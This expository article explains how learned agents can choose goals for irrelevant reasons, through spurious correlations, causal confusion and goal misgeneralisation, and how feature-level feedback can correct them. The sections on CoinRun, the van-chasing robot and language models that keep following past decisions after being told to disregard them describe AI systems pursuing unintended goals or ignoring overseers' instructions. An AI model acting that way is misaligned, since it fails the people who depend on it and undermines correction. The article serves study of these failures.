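# Agents that choose the right goal for the wrong reasons: irrelevant state features and how people correct them

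## Choosing the right goal for the wrong reason

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its situation and acts on it. A learned agent works out how to act from examples or trial and error, whereas older systems followed rules that programmers wrote by hand. A learned agent can repeatedly choose the goal its designers intended, but partly because of something irrelevant. Nobody notices, because the choice is right. When the irrelevant feature and the real reason stop occurring together, the agent may choose the wrong goal.

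An agent's state is its description of its situation at one moment. Each item in that description, such as a vehicle's position or the presence of storm signs, is a state feature. A policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions. Many agents learn their policy using a reward function, which gives states or behaviour a numerical score that the agent tries to maximise.

Goal selection is the step in which an agent decides what to do. It comes before planning, the search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, a survey of agents that choose their own objectives, describes ideal goal selection as a function that assigns a goal to every situation the agent could meet. If designers could write down the whole function, the agent could just look up its goal. They can't do that in a rich environment, so people have agents learn the function.

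### The robot and the red van

A hypothetical delivery robot chooses between two goals, delivering the next parcel and returning to its charger. Its designers want it to return whenever the battery is low, so they train it on recordings of a human operator who did that. In the recordings, the battery always ran low in the late afternoon, when a red van was always parked outside the charging depot. Earlier in the day, the battery was charged and the van was away.

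Four different rules reproduce everything the operator did:

| Battery | Van | In the recordings? | Rule "battery low" | Rule "van present" | Rule "both" | Rule "either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | present | yes | return | return | return | return |
| charged | absent | yes | deliver | deliver | deliver | deliver |
| low | absent | no | return | deliver | deliver | return |
| charged | present | no | deliver | return | deliver | return |

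The recordings cover two of the four possible states, and the rules in the table agree on those two. In each of the other two states, a rule can choose either option, so four rules fit the recordings, and the table lists all of them. The designers wanted only one of these rules. The number of rules that fit grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible states, and if the recordings cover 100 of those, 2^924 rules fit.

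Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives when the same policies are optimal for both throughout training. Suppose an environment is ambiguous between the intended objective and another that diverges badly from it elsewhere. They prove that if a training method might return any agent that performs optimally in training, it may return one that pursues the other objective in new situations. The result doesn't say how likely this is, and it assumes that the method is not biased towards some equally capable agents over others. Real learning methods are biased in this way, but not necessarily towards agents that follow the right rule.

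### How the van gets half the credit

Many agents add up evidence instead of applying a yes-or-no rule. Each feature then has a feature weight, a number for how much it counts in the choice. Let *b* be 1 when the battery is low and 0 otherwise, and let *v* be 1 when the van is present and 0 otherwise. The robot gives the goal of returning the score

score = w_b × b + w_v × v

and picks whichever goal scores higher. Say that training demands a score of 1 in the late-afternoon states and 0 in the earlier ones. Any weights meet the demand for 0, since both features are 0 there. The demand for 1 comes down to w_b + w_v = 1.

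That is one equation with two unknowns. The intended weights, 1 for the battery and 0 for the van, satisfy it, but so do 0 and 1, or 0.9 and 0.1. A common way to choose among the solutions is to take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Substituting w_v = 1 − w_b gives a sum of 2w_b² − 2w_b + 1, which is lowest at w_b = 0.5. This method therefore gives the battery and the van a weight of 0.5 each, because the sum of squares is then 0.5, compared with 1 for the intended weights.

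A programmer doesn't have to ask for small weights to end up here. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, model agents that learn from reward and value an object by a weighted sum of its features. In their model, training moves the weights only in the direction of the features that the goal object has, and stops when the sum reaches a target value. If all features are equally easy to learn, the result is

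new weights = old weights + φ × (target − old score) / (number of features present)

where φ is a list with a 1 for each feature present and a 0 for each one absent. Start both of the robot's weights at zero, set the target at 1, and the formula returns 0.5 and 0.5. Earlier experience shifts the split. If the robot already had a weight of 0.8 on the battery, only the missing 0.2 is left to share out, and the weights end at 0.9 and 0.1. Conspicuousness shifts it too. Brown and Young let features differ in how salient they are to the learner, and if the van were twice as salient as the battery reading, their full formula would give the van 0.8 of the score and the battery 0.2.

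With the even split, the score for returning drops from 1 to 0.5 when the van drives off, even though the battery is just as low as before.

An agent can also learn weights with the wrong sign. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Alice dislikes stopovers, high prices and night flights, with true weights of −5 per stop, −1 for cost and −3 for flying at night. She took the non-stop flight both times. The weights −5, +1 and +2 also explain both choices, but an assistant that learned them would book her the expensive night flight.

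### The counterfactual test

A feature is irrelevant if changing it, with all else held fixed, would not change the choice the human wants. If the van were gone but the battery were still low and the robot were in the same place with the same parcels on board, the designers would still want it to return, so the van is irrelevant. The battery is relevant because they would want something different if its reading changed from low to charged.

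Applying the same manipulation to the agent gives a counterfactual test, which changes one feature, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the agent's choice changes. If it changes when the wanted choice does not, the irrelevant feature is affecting that choice. One such check is too easy to pass, because a robot that always returns to its charger makes the same choice with and without the van. *The Right Fact, the Wrong Decision* (2026), which introduces a test of how AI systems use stored facts in scientific work, addresses this with pairs of situations that differ in a single value. The right action changes in some pairs and stays the same in others. Testing the robot requires both kinds, with one pair that differs only in the van and another that differs only in the battery.

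The counterfactual test removes the van rather than waiting for a day when it happens to be away. The van's driver may take Sundays off, when there may also be fewer parcels and emptier pavements, and any of these differences could change the robot's behaviour. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the distinction with a garden sprinkler. People water more at some times of year, so selecting the days on which the sprinkler ran for ten minutes also selects for season. Deliberately turning the sprinkler on for ten minutes breaks that link.

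This method takes human labour because the recorded data doesn't include the altered situations. Someone has to create them and say what the right choice in each would be. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), which uses counterfactual quantities to sort misleading features in text, lists this labour among its limitations, since a person must at the very least go through the altered examples.

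Developers usually rely on an easier check. They hold back part of the data during training and measure how often the agent gets it right. This check is useless for the robot because the held-back recordings come from the same street and the same afternoons. They contain only the two states on which all four rules agree, so every rule scores 100%, and would still do so with more recordings from the same source.

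A few exceptions in the data don't help much either. Suppose the van is missing from one low-battery state in a thousand. A held-back set of 200 low-battery states then has about an 82% chance of containing no such case. If it contains one, a wrong choice there lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, which most people would put down to noise. The fault is exposed by a distribution shift, where the situations met in use differ from those met in training. Held-back data excludes this shift because it comes from the same source as the training data.

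### Three situations that look alike in training

The damage an irrelevant feature does can vary widely. In this example, the robot still has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the rival goal of delivering the next parcel scores 0.3 for a routine parcel and 0.7 for an urgent one.

In the mildest case, the agent gives weight to an irrelevant feature but still makes the right choice. For example, when the van is away, the battery is low and the next parcel is routine, returning to the charger scores 0.5 and delivering scores 0.3, so the robot correctly returns. The fault is visible only in the scores or the weights, so someone who watches only the choice would miss it.

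If the parcel is urgent, the feature changes the robot's choice. Delivering now scores 0.7 and recharging scores 0.5, so the robot carries on until it stops in the street. It can also make the opposite mistake, going to the charger unnecessarily when its battery is charged, the parcel is routine and the van is in its usual place.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), a study of image classifiers, draws the line between harmless and harmful features slightly differently. It counts a misleading feature as harmful when the feature alone triggers the decision and the real object is absent. That definition covers the pointless trip but would miss the flat battery, which is the worse error for a robot and happens when the real reason is present but the incidental one is absent.

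In the last situation, the irrelevant feature has become the agent's goal, rather than a bad reason for choosing a good one. For example, a robot might learn from rewards for reaching the depot, where a van is always parked. Driving to the van brings the same reward as driving to the charger, so the robot can learn to pursue the van. When the van later parks two streets away, the robot steers competently around pedestrians and kerbs to reach it, even though its battery is running down.

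Researchers have three established names for troubles of this sort, and they don't line up one to one with the three situations.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. It is a property of the data, and it can lead to all three situations. It does no harm if the learner gives the feature no weight.

An agent that learns by imitating an expert can come to give weight to an irrelevant feature through causal confusion, which means treating something that merely accompanies the expert's choice as its cause. The robot that learned from the operator's recordings is an example. Its confusion may go unnoticed while it chooses the right goals, or may lead it to choose a wrong one.

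Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the objective that the designers rewarded from the one that best describes the agent's behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent rewarded for reaching the coin ran past it to the end of the level. The robot that chases the van is another example of goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates this from goal misspecification, where the goal people give the system is itself a poor proxy for what they want.

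Whether a choice changed by an irrelevant feature also counts as goal misgeneralisation depends on how readily one attributes goals to an agent. Shah and colleagues require that the agent could still achieve the intended goal and that its behaviour fits a different goal. One could say the stranded robot competently pursued "charge when the battery is low, unless the van is away and the parcel is urgent", and the definition does not rule out a goal this strange. Shah and colleagues also allow that a misled image classifier can be viewed as having misgeneralised its goal, while Langosco and colleagues think that skill and goal are hard to separate in systems that only label inputs. No version of the term covers a weight on an irrelevant feature that has not yet changed a choice.

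### Who decides what is irrelevant

The definition depends on the choice the human wants, but it doesn't specify which human or what range of situations. Suppose the van belongs to an electrician who has to be on site for the charger to work. When the van is away, a robot with a low battery should look for another charger. The van now matters a good deal, even though the recordings could be identical to those from a case where it doesn't matter.

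Statistics offers a seemingly neutral definition, that a correlation is spurious if it is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition. Far more often, researchers objected to a correlation because it would fail to generalise to new data (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104). Others objected that it could cause social or ethical harm (80) or that a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave more than one reason. These judgements can conflict. For example, tides and moonlight rise and fall together because the phase of the moon drives both. The correlation between them is spurious by the causal definition, but it is steady enough to be useful for prediction.

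The appeal to generalisation also has a gap. Bell and Wang point out that no learned function can work under every possible distribution, because every correlation breaks in some distribution. Researchers who ask for generalisation therefore have some range of situations in mind, but they rarely specify it. The weight the robot gives to the van does no harm if the robot will only ever work on one street, in hours when the van is there, but it should matter a great deal to a designer who plans to sell the robot in other towns.

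The designer also cannot list everything that might change. Shah and colleagues note that training always leaves countless background features fixed, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war, and that a learned goal may depend on any of them.

### Feedback on the choice and feedback on the features

People can correct such an agent by telling it which choice was right ("return to the charger") or by giving feature-level feedback, which tells it which features should matter ("the battery is the reason, and the van has nothing to do with it"). *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes an early system that accepted both. An expert could recommend a different goal or criticise the weights behind a correct one, for instance where a helicopter's position had counted towards the decision to send a ship to shelter.

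Feedback on the robot's choice in a late-afternoon state gives the equation w_b + w_v = 1, and feedback in more such states only repeats it. Choice feedback can determine both weights only if someone finds or stages a state where the battery is low and the van is away, which adds w_b = 1. Feature-level feedback adds w_v = 0 directly, in the familiar late-afternoon state, before anything has gone wrong.

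It does demand more of both the person and the agent. The person has to suspect that the van influences the agent's choice, or be able to see that it does. The agent needs a feature that corresponds to "van", which is easy when its state is a list of named items and hard when it is a camera image.

Ruling out one irrelevant feature may also increase the weight on another. If the hour of the day is a third feature that always accompanies a low battery, the weights with the smallest sum of squares are one third each. If a person then rules out the van, the battery and the hour get half each, so the robot still gives half the weight to something irrelevant. A person who says that only the battery matters rules out both the van and the hour, and this correction is right as long as nothing else matters.

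## A ship's agent and the helicopter's position

T-ARTUE is the early system that accepted feedback on both choices and features. Powell and colleagues at Indiana University, Knexus Research and the US Naval Research Laboratory presented it in 2011 as an agent that learns to choose goals for a navy ship in a training simulator. It recorded each situation in full, down to the coordinates of every vehicle, and at first gave every item the same weight. The ship could therefore take shelter from a storm partly because a helicopter was in a particular place.

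### The simulator and the hand-written agent

The simulator, the TAO Sandbox, trains the US Navy's tactical action officers in anti-submarine warfare. *Towards Research on Goal Reasoning with the TAO Sandbox* (Auslander, Molineaux and colleagues, 2009) reports that the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport had used it in a course since 2008. Trainees command ships, planes and helicopters on a map and hunt for submarines whose positions they don't know. Auslander and colleagues wrote an interface that lets a software agent take the trainee's place, receiving a description of the simulation's state and sending back orders.

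Their example of a mission going wrong also involves a helicopter. The agent sends it to identify an unknown ship and plans the flight assuming that the ship will hold its course. The ship turns round, and the helicopter finishes its flight without coming within sight of it. The agent has to notice that something went wrong, work out what happened and decide what to do next.

Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, introduced a design for agents that do this, which they called goal-driven autonomy. The planner produces a list of actions together with the state it expects after each one. While the agent carries out the plan, it goes through four steps:

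1. Discrepancy detection compares the observed state with the expected one.
2. Explanation generation looks for a cause of any difference, such as an approaching storm.
3. Goal generation proposes a goal in response, such as getting the ship to shelter.
4. Goal management adds the new goal to those already pending, changes or drops others if necessary, and selects the one that the planner will work on next.

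Molineaux and colleagues' agent, ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events), generated goals from hand-written rules called principles. Each principle describes a kind of situation, the goal it calls for and how important that goal is. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) summarises the three scenarios in which ARTUE ran. In Scouting, a ship is identifying nearby vessels when a submarine attacks. In Iceberg, a ship is carrying cargo when lightning strikes an iceberg and a severe storm arises, so it has to find shelter and rescue people from a sinking vessel. In SubHunt, the ship has to destroy a submarine and sweep the mines it lays.

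A helicopter's position can affect a principle about storms only if somebody writes it in. But ARTUE can't respond properly to a situation nobody wrote a principle for. Powell and colleagues therefore replaced the principles in T-ARTUE (the T stands for "trainable") with knowledge that the agent learns from an expert.

McKenney and Ruml argue that an agent doesn't need a separate store of goal knowledge. Their agent has a penalty for each bad event, such as 20 when a cargo ship takes damage and 80 when it sinks. A planner simulates many possible worlds and picks the action with the lowest average penalty. In 200 randomly generated grid worlds with hidden submarines, this planner incurred lower penalties than fixed patrols or simple reactions to attacks, but McKenney and Ruml did not compare it with ARTUE. A helicopter's position would affect such an agent only by changing the predicted penalties.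 But somebody still has to write down the penalties and a model of how ships and submarines behave, and a mistake in either could introduce an irrelevant feature.

### How the helicopter got its weight

T-ARTUE chooses goals by looking up similar past situations. Each stored case pairs a problem with a solution. The problem consists of the recorded state, the discrepancy and its explanation, all written as literals. A literal is a short logical statement, such as (storm-signs) or (at-x helicopter1 35), which means that a helicopter's x-coordinate is 35. Each problem has 40 to 70 literals. The solution is a goal, such as (sheltered ship1), and its intensity, a fixed number for how important the goal is.

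Each literal acts as a state feature, and each case has its own weights for its literals. When T-ARTUE observes a discrepancy, it compares the current problem with every stored one. It adds up the weights of the stored literals that also appear in the current problem and divides by the total weight of the stored case, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1. It then adjusts for intensity, but limits the adjustment so that a very important goal from a poorly matching case can't beat a less important goal from a close match. Finally, T-ARTUE adopts the goal of the most similar case.

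The delivery robot gave weight to the van because the van always accompanied a low battery. The helicopter's position gets weight even without such a correlation, because T-ARTUE sets every weight in a new case to 1. Powell and colleagues estimate that one to five literals are typically enough to identify when a goal applies. In a case with 50 literals, at least 45 would then be irrelevant, and these start with at least 90% of the weight. The helicopter's position takes up two literals, one for each coordinate, so it initially counts for twice as much as the signs of a storm.

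Matching is also all or nothing, so if the stored coordinate is 35, a helicopter at 36 matches no better than one at the far edge of the map. Ships and aircraft keep moving, so many of the literals in an old storm case will not match a new storm.

Suppose a storm is approaching and T-ARTUE has two stored cases of 50 literals each, one from an earlier storm and one from a calm day spent carrying cargo. This example leaves out the adjustment for intensity. The storm case matches the current problem on 20 literals, including the storm signs, so its similarity is 0.40. The cargo case matches on 35, because more of the vehicles are where they were that day, so its similarity is 0.70. Because the cargo case is more similar, the ship keeps carrying cargo into the storm.

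If the storm signs keep their weight of 1 but the storm case's other 49 weights drop to 0.01, the matching literals have a combined weight of 1 + 19 × 0.01 = 1.19, out of a total of 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49. The similarity rises to about 0.80, and the ship takes shelter.

| Weights in the storm case | Literals that match | Storm case | Cargo case | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 1 | storm signs and 19 others | 0.40 | 0.70 | carry cargo |
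| storm signs 1, others 0.01 | storm signs and 19 others | 0.80 | 0.70 | shelter |
| storm signs 1, others 0.01 | storm signs only | 0.67 | 0.70 | carry cargo |
| storm signs 1, others 0 | storm signs only | 1.00 | 0.70 | shelter |

The third row shows that small weights can still do harm when there are many of them. Forty-nine weights of 0.01 add up to about a third of the storm case's total weight. If none of those literals match, the ship ignores the storm again.

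Equal weights can also produce the right goal for the wrong reason. Suppose the storm case matches on 36 literals, including the storm signs and both of the helicopter's coordinates. Its similarity is 0.72, just above the cargo case's 0.70, so the ship correctly takes shelter. If only the helicopter's position changes, to one that neither case contains, the storm case matches on 34 literals, its similarity drops to 0.68, and the ship sails on. The storm is as close as before, so T-ARTUE has failed the counterfactual test. With the reduced weights, moving the helicopter would only lower the similarity from 0.91 to 0.89, and the ship would still take shelter.

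### Questions, rules and criticism

T-ARTUE can ask an expert for help during a run in two ways. The simpler one is a goal selection query, in which it presents a full description of the state and the types of goal it can handle, and the expert replies with a goal. The answer becomes a new case, again with every weight at 1.

T-ARTUE is more likely to ask the expert when its best stored case is a poor match. This saves the expert's time, but the decision to ask depends on the same similarity score that the helicopter's position distorts. In the first row of the table, the cargo case looks like a fairly good match because 35 literals agree, even though none of them is a reason to keep going in a storm. The irrelevant features lead the agent to choose the wrong goal and also make it less likely to ask the expert about that choice.

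In the other query, T-ARTUE asks the expert to confirm a general rule. To form one, it looks for literals that appear together in at least three cases with the same goal. It starts with single literals, then builds pairs and larger sets until it finds no more that meet this threshold. The largest sets become the conditions of the rules. If the cases share only the signs of a storm, the expert sees the rule "if there are storm signs, select the goal of sheltering ship1".

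This method can also pick up coincidences. Suppose helicopter1 was at x = 35 in three storms because its landing pad was there. Since T-ARTUE builds its rules from the largest sets, the condition would be "storm signs and helicopter1 at x = 35". More storms wouldn't remove the coincidence, because three cases are enough to support a rule, however many others there are. The expert can confirm some of the proposed rules or reject them all, but can't remove part of a condition at this stage. If the expert rejects them all, they have to supply a goal and its intensity, which adds another case with equal weights.

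Once the expert confirms a rule, T-ARTUE finds every stored case that matches it and adjusts the weights in those cases. The target for each literal is the probability that it appears in the confirmed rules. T-ARTUE moves the weights towards their targets by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes numbers in the direction that reduces an error. If the only confirmed rule mentions only storm signs, their target is 1 and the target for every other literal is 0. But if the expert carelessly confirms the rule that includes the helicopter's x-coordinate, that literal gets a target of 1 as well.

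After a run, the expert can ask T-ARTUE to justify its decisions and then criticise them. In one kind of criticism, the expert recommends a different goal. For example, T-ARTUE may have learned to resume carrying cargo after a storm, even when a nearby ship is asking for assistance. The expert points to that moment and says the goal should have been to help the other ship.

T-ARTUE then creates rules from the differences between the stored problem and the current one, and changes the weights without asking the expert to confirm the changes. These differences include the request for assistance, but also the position of any vehicle that has moved in the meantime. Correcting the goal can therefore lead T-ARTUE to give new weight to the helicopter's position. Powell and colleagues acknowledge that these automatic changes may need correcting after later runs.

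The other kind of criticism addresses the weights directly. In Powell and colleagues' example, T-ARTUE correctly chooses to shelter ship1, but bases the choice on three literals: (storm-signs), (at-x helicopter1 35) and (at-y helicopter1 49). The expert replies that the storm signs are the only relevant literal. T-ARTUE turns this reply into a rule that links storm signs to shelter, and adjusts the weights as it would for a confirmed rule.

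This reply rules out everything else at once, like telling the delivery robot that only the battery matters. It sets a target of 0 for both the helicopter's coordinates and for dozens of literals the expert may never have looked at, including any relevant one the expert forgot.

Keeping separate weights for each case is also useful because the helicopter's position doesn't matter for sheltering ship1 but matters a great deal for identifying a ship that only an aircraft can reach in time. Removing the position from the state would correct the first case, but the agent would then lack information it needs in the second.

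### What the tests measured

Powell and colleagues trained T-ARTUE on two scenarios. Sub Hunt involves submarines, mines and a ship in distress, and Iceberg involves a fast-approaching storm, an iceberg and a sinking ship. They did 10 training runs per scenario, each with 30 trials under randomly generated conditions. Programs that always gave the right answer replaced human experts. They compared T-ARTUE with ARTUE, which used hand-written principles.

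When the simulated expert criticised every error, T-ARTUE reached 90% of the optimum after 5 trials in Sub Hunt and 15 in Iceberg, and stayed there. It averaged 26.9 queries per training run in Sub Hunt and 11.2 in Iceberg. In Iceberg, 90% of the queries came in the first ten trials, whereas in Sub Hunt they were spread more evenly. Powell and colleagues left the reason for this difference to future research.

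They then varied the probability that the expert would criticise T-ARTUE for choosing a wrong goal, setting it to 0, 0.2, 0.6 or 1. Less criticism slowed learning but had little effect on long-term performance, as long as there was some. With none, T-ARTUE sometimes never reached a high level of performance and could fail catastrophically. Powell and colleagues explain that it had made an incorrect assumption early on, which the queries could not correct. This fits the weakness in how T-ARTUE decides when to ask, since a wrong case with a high similarity makes a query less likely.

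The results show that an attentive expert can teach T-ARTUE to choose goals nearly as well as the hand-written agent does. We can't tell from them how much the expert's remark about the helicopter would help, because Powell and colleagues did not measure the effect of criticising weights separately from that of correcting goals. The simulated experts, as described, reacted to wrong goals, so they would have had nothing to criticise in the paper's example, where the agent chose the right goal.

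A direct test would train one agent with corrections of its goals only and another with criticism of its weights as well. It would then move the helicopter during a storm and compare how often each agent changed its goal. The trials partly tested this, since their random conditions put vehicles in different places. But they measured performance during training and never put the trained agent in new kinds of situations. T-ARTUE could have kept a fair amount of weight on irrelevant positions without performing any worse.

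### Rules that a trainer revises

Goal-driven autonomy has no process for suspending or revising a goal whose plan can't go ahead. Aha gives this as one reason for developing a longer cycle of steps for each goal. ActorSim, a Naval Research Laboratory toolkit, uses this longer cycle. Programmers originally wrote ActorSim's goal rules by hand, in Java. In *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules*, Brameld, Castro and colleagues (2024) let a trainer teach it the rules instead. They used ripple-down rules, a method devised by Paul Compton, which pathologists first used to teach a computer to interpret blood tests.

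The method assumes that experts can compare cases more easily than they can explain their judgments. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*, the reasoning experts use to judge a case remains implicit, and they are better at identifying what distinguishes one case from another. A ripple-down system therefore never requires a complete theory from the expert. When the system makes a mistake, the expert identifies what is different about that case.

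Brameld and colleagues tested the system in RoboCup Rescue, a simulation of a city after an earthquake. Fire crews, ambulances and police have to find civilians, dig them out, put out fires and clear roads. The system starts with one rule, to do nothing. Suppose a fire crew is buried in rubble and the system has no goal for it. The trainer pauses the simulation, or rewinds it to the moment of the mistake, selects the crew and assigns the goal "unbury".

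The trainer must then select from a list the properties that justify this goal. In Brameld and colleagues' example, the description has three properties: the crew is buried, it is injured, and it is a rescue agent rather than a civilian. The trainer picks the first, and the rule becomes "do nothing, except if this person is buried, then unbury". The other two properties don't affect the rule. The system also keeps a copy of the description, called a cornerstone case, to record why the exception exists.

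Cornerstone cases make later corrections easier. Suppose the trainer sees a crew digging for someone who has died, and decides the crew should help the living first. The system displays the injured crew from the cornerstone case beside the dead person, and the trainer only has to point out the difference in health. The system adds an exception for the dead beneath the rule about buried people, and the rule still gives the right answer for the injured crew. If no existing rule covers a situation, the system adds an alternative rule instead of an exception.

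Ripple-down rules therefore let a person mark which features matter as a normal part of each correction. T-ARTUE's expert could correct a goal without giving the reason, and the agent's guess at the reason could again include the helicopter's position. With ripple-down rules, a property that the trainer doesn't select also has no influence at all on the new rule, whereas irrelevant literals in T-ARTUE could keep small weights that add up.

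The trainer's own mistakes are harder to catch. A trainer who selects "buried" and "rescue agent" for the fire crew creates a rule that works until a civilian is trapped. Like T-ARTUE's simulated experts, the trainer steps in only after disagreeing with a goal, and so has no reason to correct the rule while the goals are right. Anyone who reads the rule can at least see the faulty condition.

Brameld and colleagues first taught the system in a small test city with 3 agents and 37 buildings. They then moved the rules to a map of Kobe with 90 agents and 757 buildings. The original rule for roads cleared a blockage only when an agent requested it, so the trainer added another rule for roads where civilians were trapped. On a third map, of Montreal, the system created 1,380 goals for 36 agents and needed no further changes.

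This is encouraging evidence that rules with few conditions transfer to new places, because the rules did not refer to any particular street or building. But it is more a demonstration than a controlled test, since Brameld and colleagues did not report what share of the goals was wrong or compare the system with one that had to work out the relevant properties itself. The system also took between one and ten seconds to respond, but the competition allows only one second.

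### Past cases in language-model agents

Stored cases are in use again in agents built on language models, but usually no person marks the relevant features. *Memento* (2025) describes an agent that keeps a bank of cases, each recording a state, an action and a reward. The language model stays fixed, and the agent uses rewards to learn a policy for retrieving cases. The design has no step in which a person names the features that should count.

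*Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores lessons in words. After each task, the system analyses its logs, classifies failures such as timeouts or badly formatted output, and writes advice for next time, such as rechecking a field's format. It stores what it has learned as background knowledge, rules for avoiding errors, templates for methods that worked, and an ordering of cases by difficulty. The agent got the top score of 4.0 on all six kinds of task, while the best alternative scored 1.3 on the most open-ended one.

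That system has no equivalent of a feature weight, and no expert took part in the experiments. Ma and colleagues suggest that experts could identify the root cause of a failure or decide which experiences to keep, which would bring back something like T-ARTUE's criticism. Without such criticism, the system can record a plausible but wrong cause and pass it to other agents along with the useful lessons. The tests used only 15 samples per task and did not measure such errors.

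Users of these agents may not have time for detailed criticism. In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that a user evaluates each piece of work once and moves on. In their testbed, a simulated user returns a score and a comment on the finished work. The comment could mention a misleading feature only if the user can detect it from the result.

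A misleading case can strongly influence an agent that retrieves it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. When the memory contained noisy records, performance was much lower even for close matches. So a close match doesn't protect against a bad record, just as matching 35 literals didn't make the cargo case a good guide to a storm.

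In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models written policies for refunds, warranties and claims, and asked them to decide 65 requests that could go either way. Each request came with three almost identical past cases. When they changed the decisions recorded for those cases from "deny" to "approve" and left everything else alone, the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose by 39.1 percentage points.

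They also tried telling the model what to ignore, which is the closest equivalent here to the expert's remark about the helicopter. In this experiment, the effect of the recorded decisions was 39.0 points without any instruction. Telling DeepSeek to disregard past decisions and use only the written criteria and the facts of the request reduced the effect to 29.1 points. Telling it instead that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide reduced the effect to 21.8. A person can therefore mark a feature as irrelevant in plain language, but the model still gives it considerable weight. In T-ARTUE, the expert's remark set a numerical target for the weight, so anyone could check how close the weight came to it.

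Without such an instruction, the recorded decisions are arguably relevant. On a close call, they may show how a company interprets a vague clause, and a new employee would sensibly take them into account. But once the instruction is given, the person in charge has settled the question, and the remaining 29.1 points are an error.

Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions. Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.1 Sol moved slightly in the opposite direction in one set of tests. Yao and colleagues tried the instructions only on DeepSeek.

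The past cases still skewed the models' decisions when the recorded decisions were left out. All six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points less likely to approve the new request when the facts of the past cases called for approval than when they called for denial. DeepSeek showed the same pattern with a guest who wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented apartment ran out after ten minutes. It approved the refund in all six attempts when the other cases were weak complaints, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. When the other guests had no hot water, no running water or a cancelled stay, it refused all six times and called the problem a minor inconvenience.

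## The brake light in imitation learning

In behavioural cloning, developers record what an expert observes and does at each moment, then train a policy to predict the expert's action from the observation. The hypothetical delivery robot learned this way. The method needs no reward function or hand-written rules, but the recordings don't include the expert's reasons. T-ARTUE's expert could read a short list of literals and reply that only the storm signs mattered, but a policy that learns to drive from recordings usually gets a camera image and no such reply.

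A cloned policy typically chooses actions, such as braking, rather than goals. Whether an agent chooses actions or goals, an irrelevant feature gains weight because it predicts what the expert did.

### How an action leaves a trace

An expert's actions change what the expert observes next. When a driver presses the brake, a light may come on on the dashboard. A driver who was braking a tenth of a second ago is probably still braking, so the light predicts the next action very well, even though it is an effect of braking and not a reason for it.

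*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses this light in a thought experiment about two policies trained on the same drives. One gets images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well in the recordings. On the road, the policy with the covered dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only when the brake light is already on. The paper's experiments used simpler tasks.

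The brake light is irrelevant by the counterfactual test, since switching it on by hand wouldn't make a human driver brake. The delivery robot's red van accompanied a low battery by coincidence, but the driver's braking turns on the brake light, so the correlation will appear in any recording that shows the light. The correlation breaks down when the policy is driving, because the light then depends on the policy's actions. If the policy fails to brake, the light stays off, which makes the policy less likely to brake.

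*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only when the car sets off. In a 40-second recording with ten frames per second, that would be one error in 400 frames, or 99.75% accuracy. If this policy controlled the car, the car would never set off.

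Engineers knew about this danger long before it had a name. In 2006, Muller and colleagues warned that a driving robot given several camera frames at once would learn to predict whatever turn it was already making, and that "the robot would simply turn in circles". Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues quote this warning in a talk on *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*.

### Better predictions, worse control

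De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Hopper uses a simulated one-legged robot, and the other three tasks are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs that had learned each task from rewards.

For each task, they trained two policies on the same demonstrations with the same type of neural network. One policy could also see the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol on the screen in the Atari games. The other saw random noise in place of the number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the unaltered screen in the Atari games.

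Both policies predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The policy without the marker approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while the policy with the marker needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the marker predicted the held-out actions better but scored lower when it played.

De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one received the car's past positions. Perplexity measures how poorly a policy predicts held-back actions, so lower is better.

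| Policy | Perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

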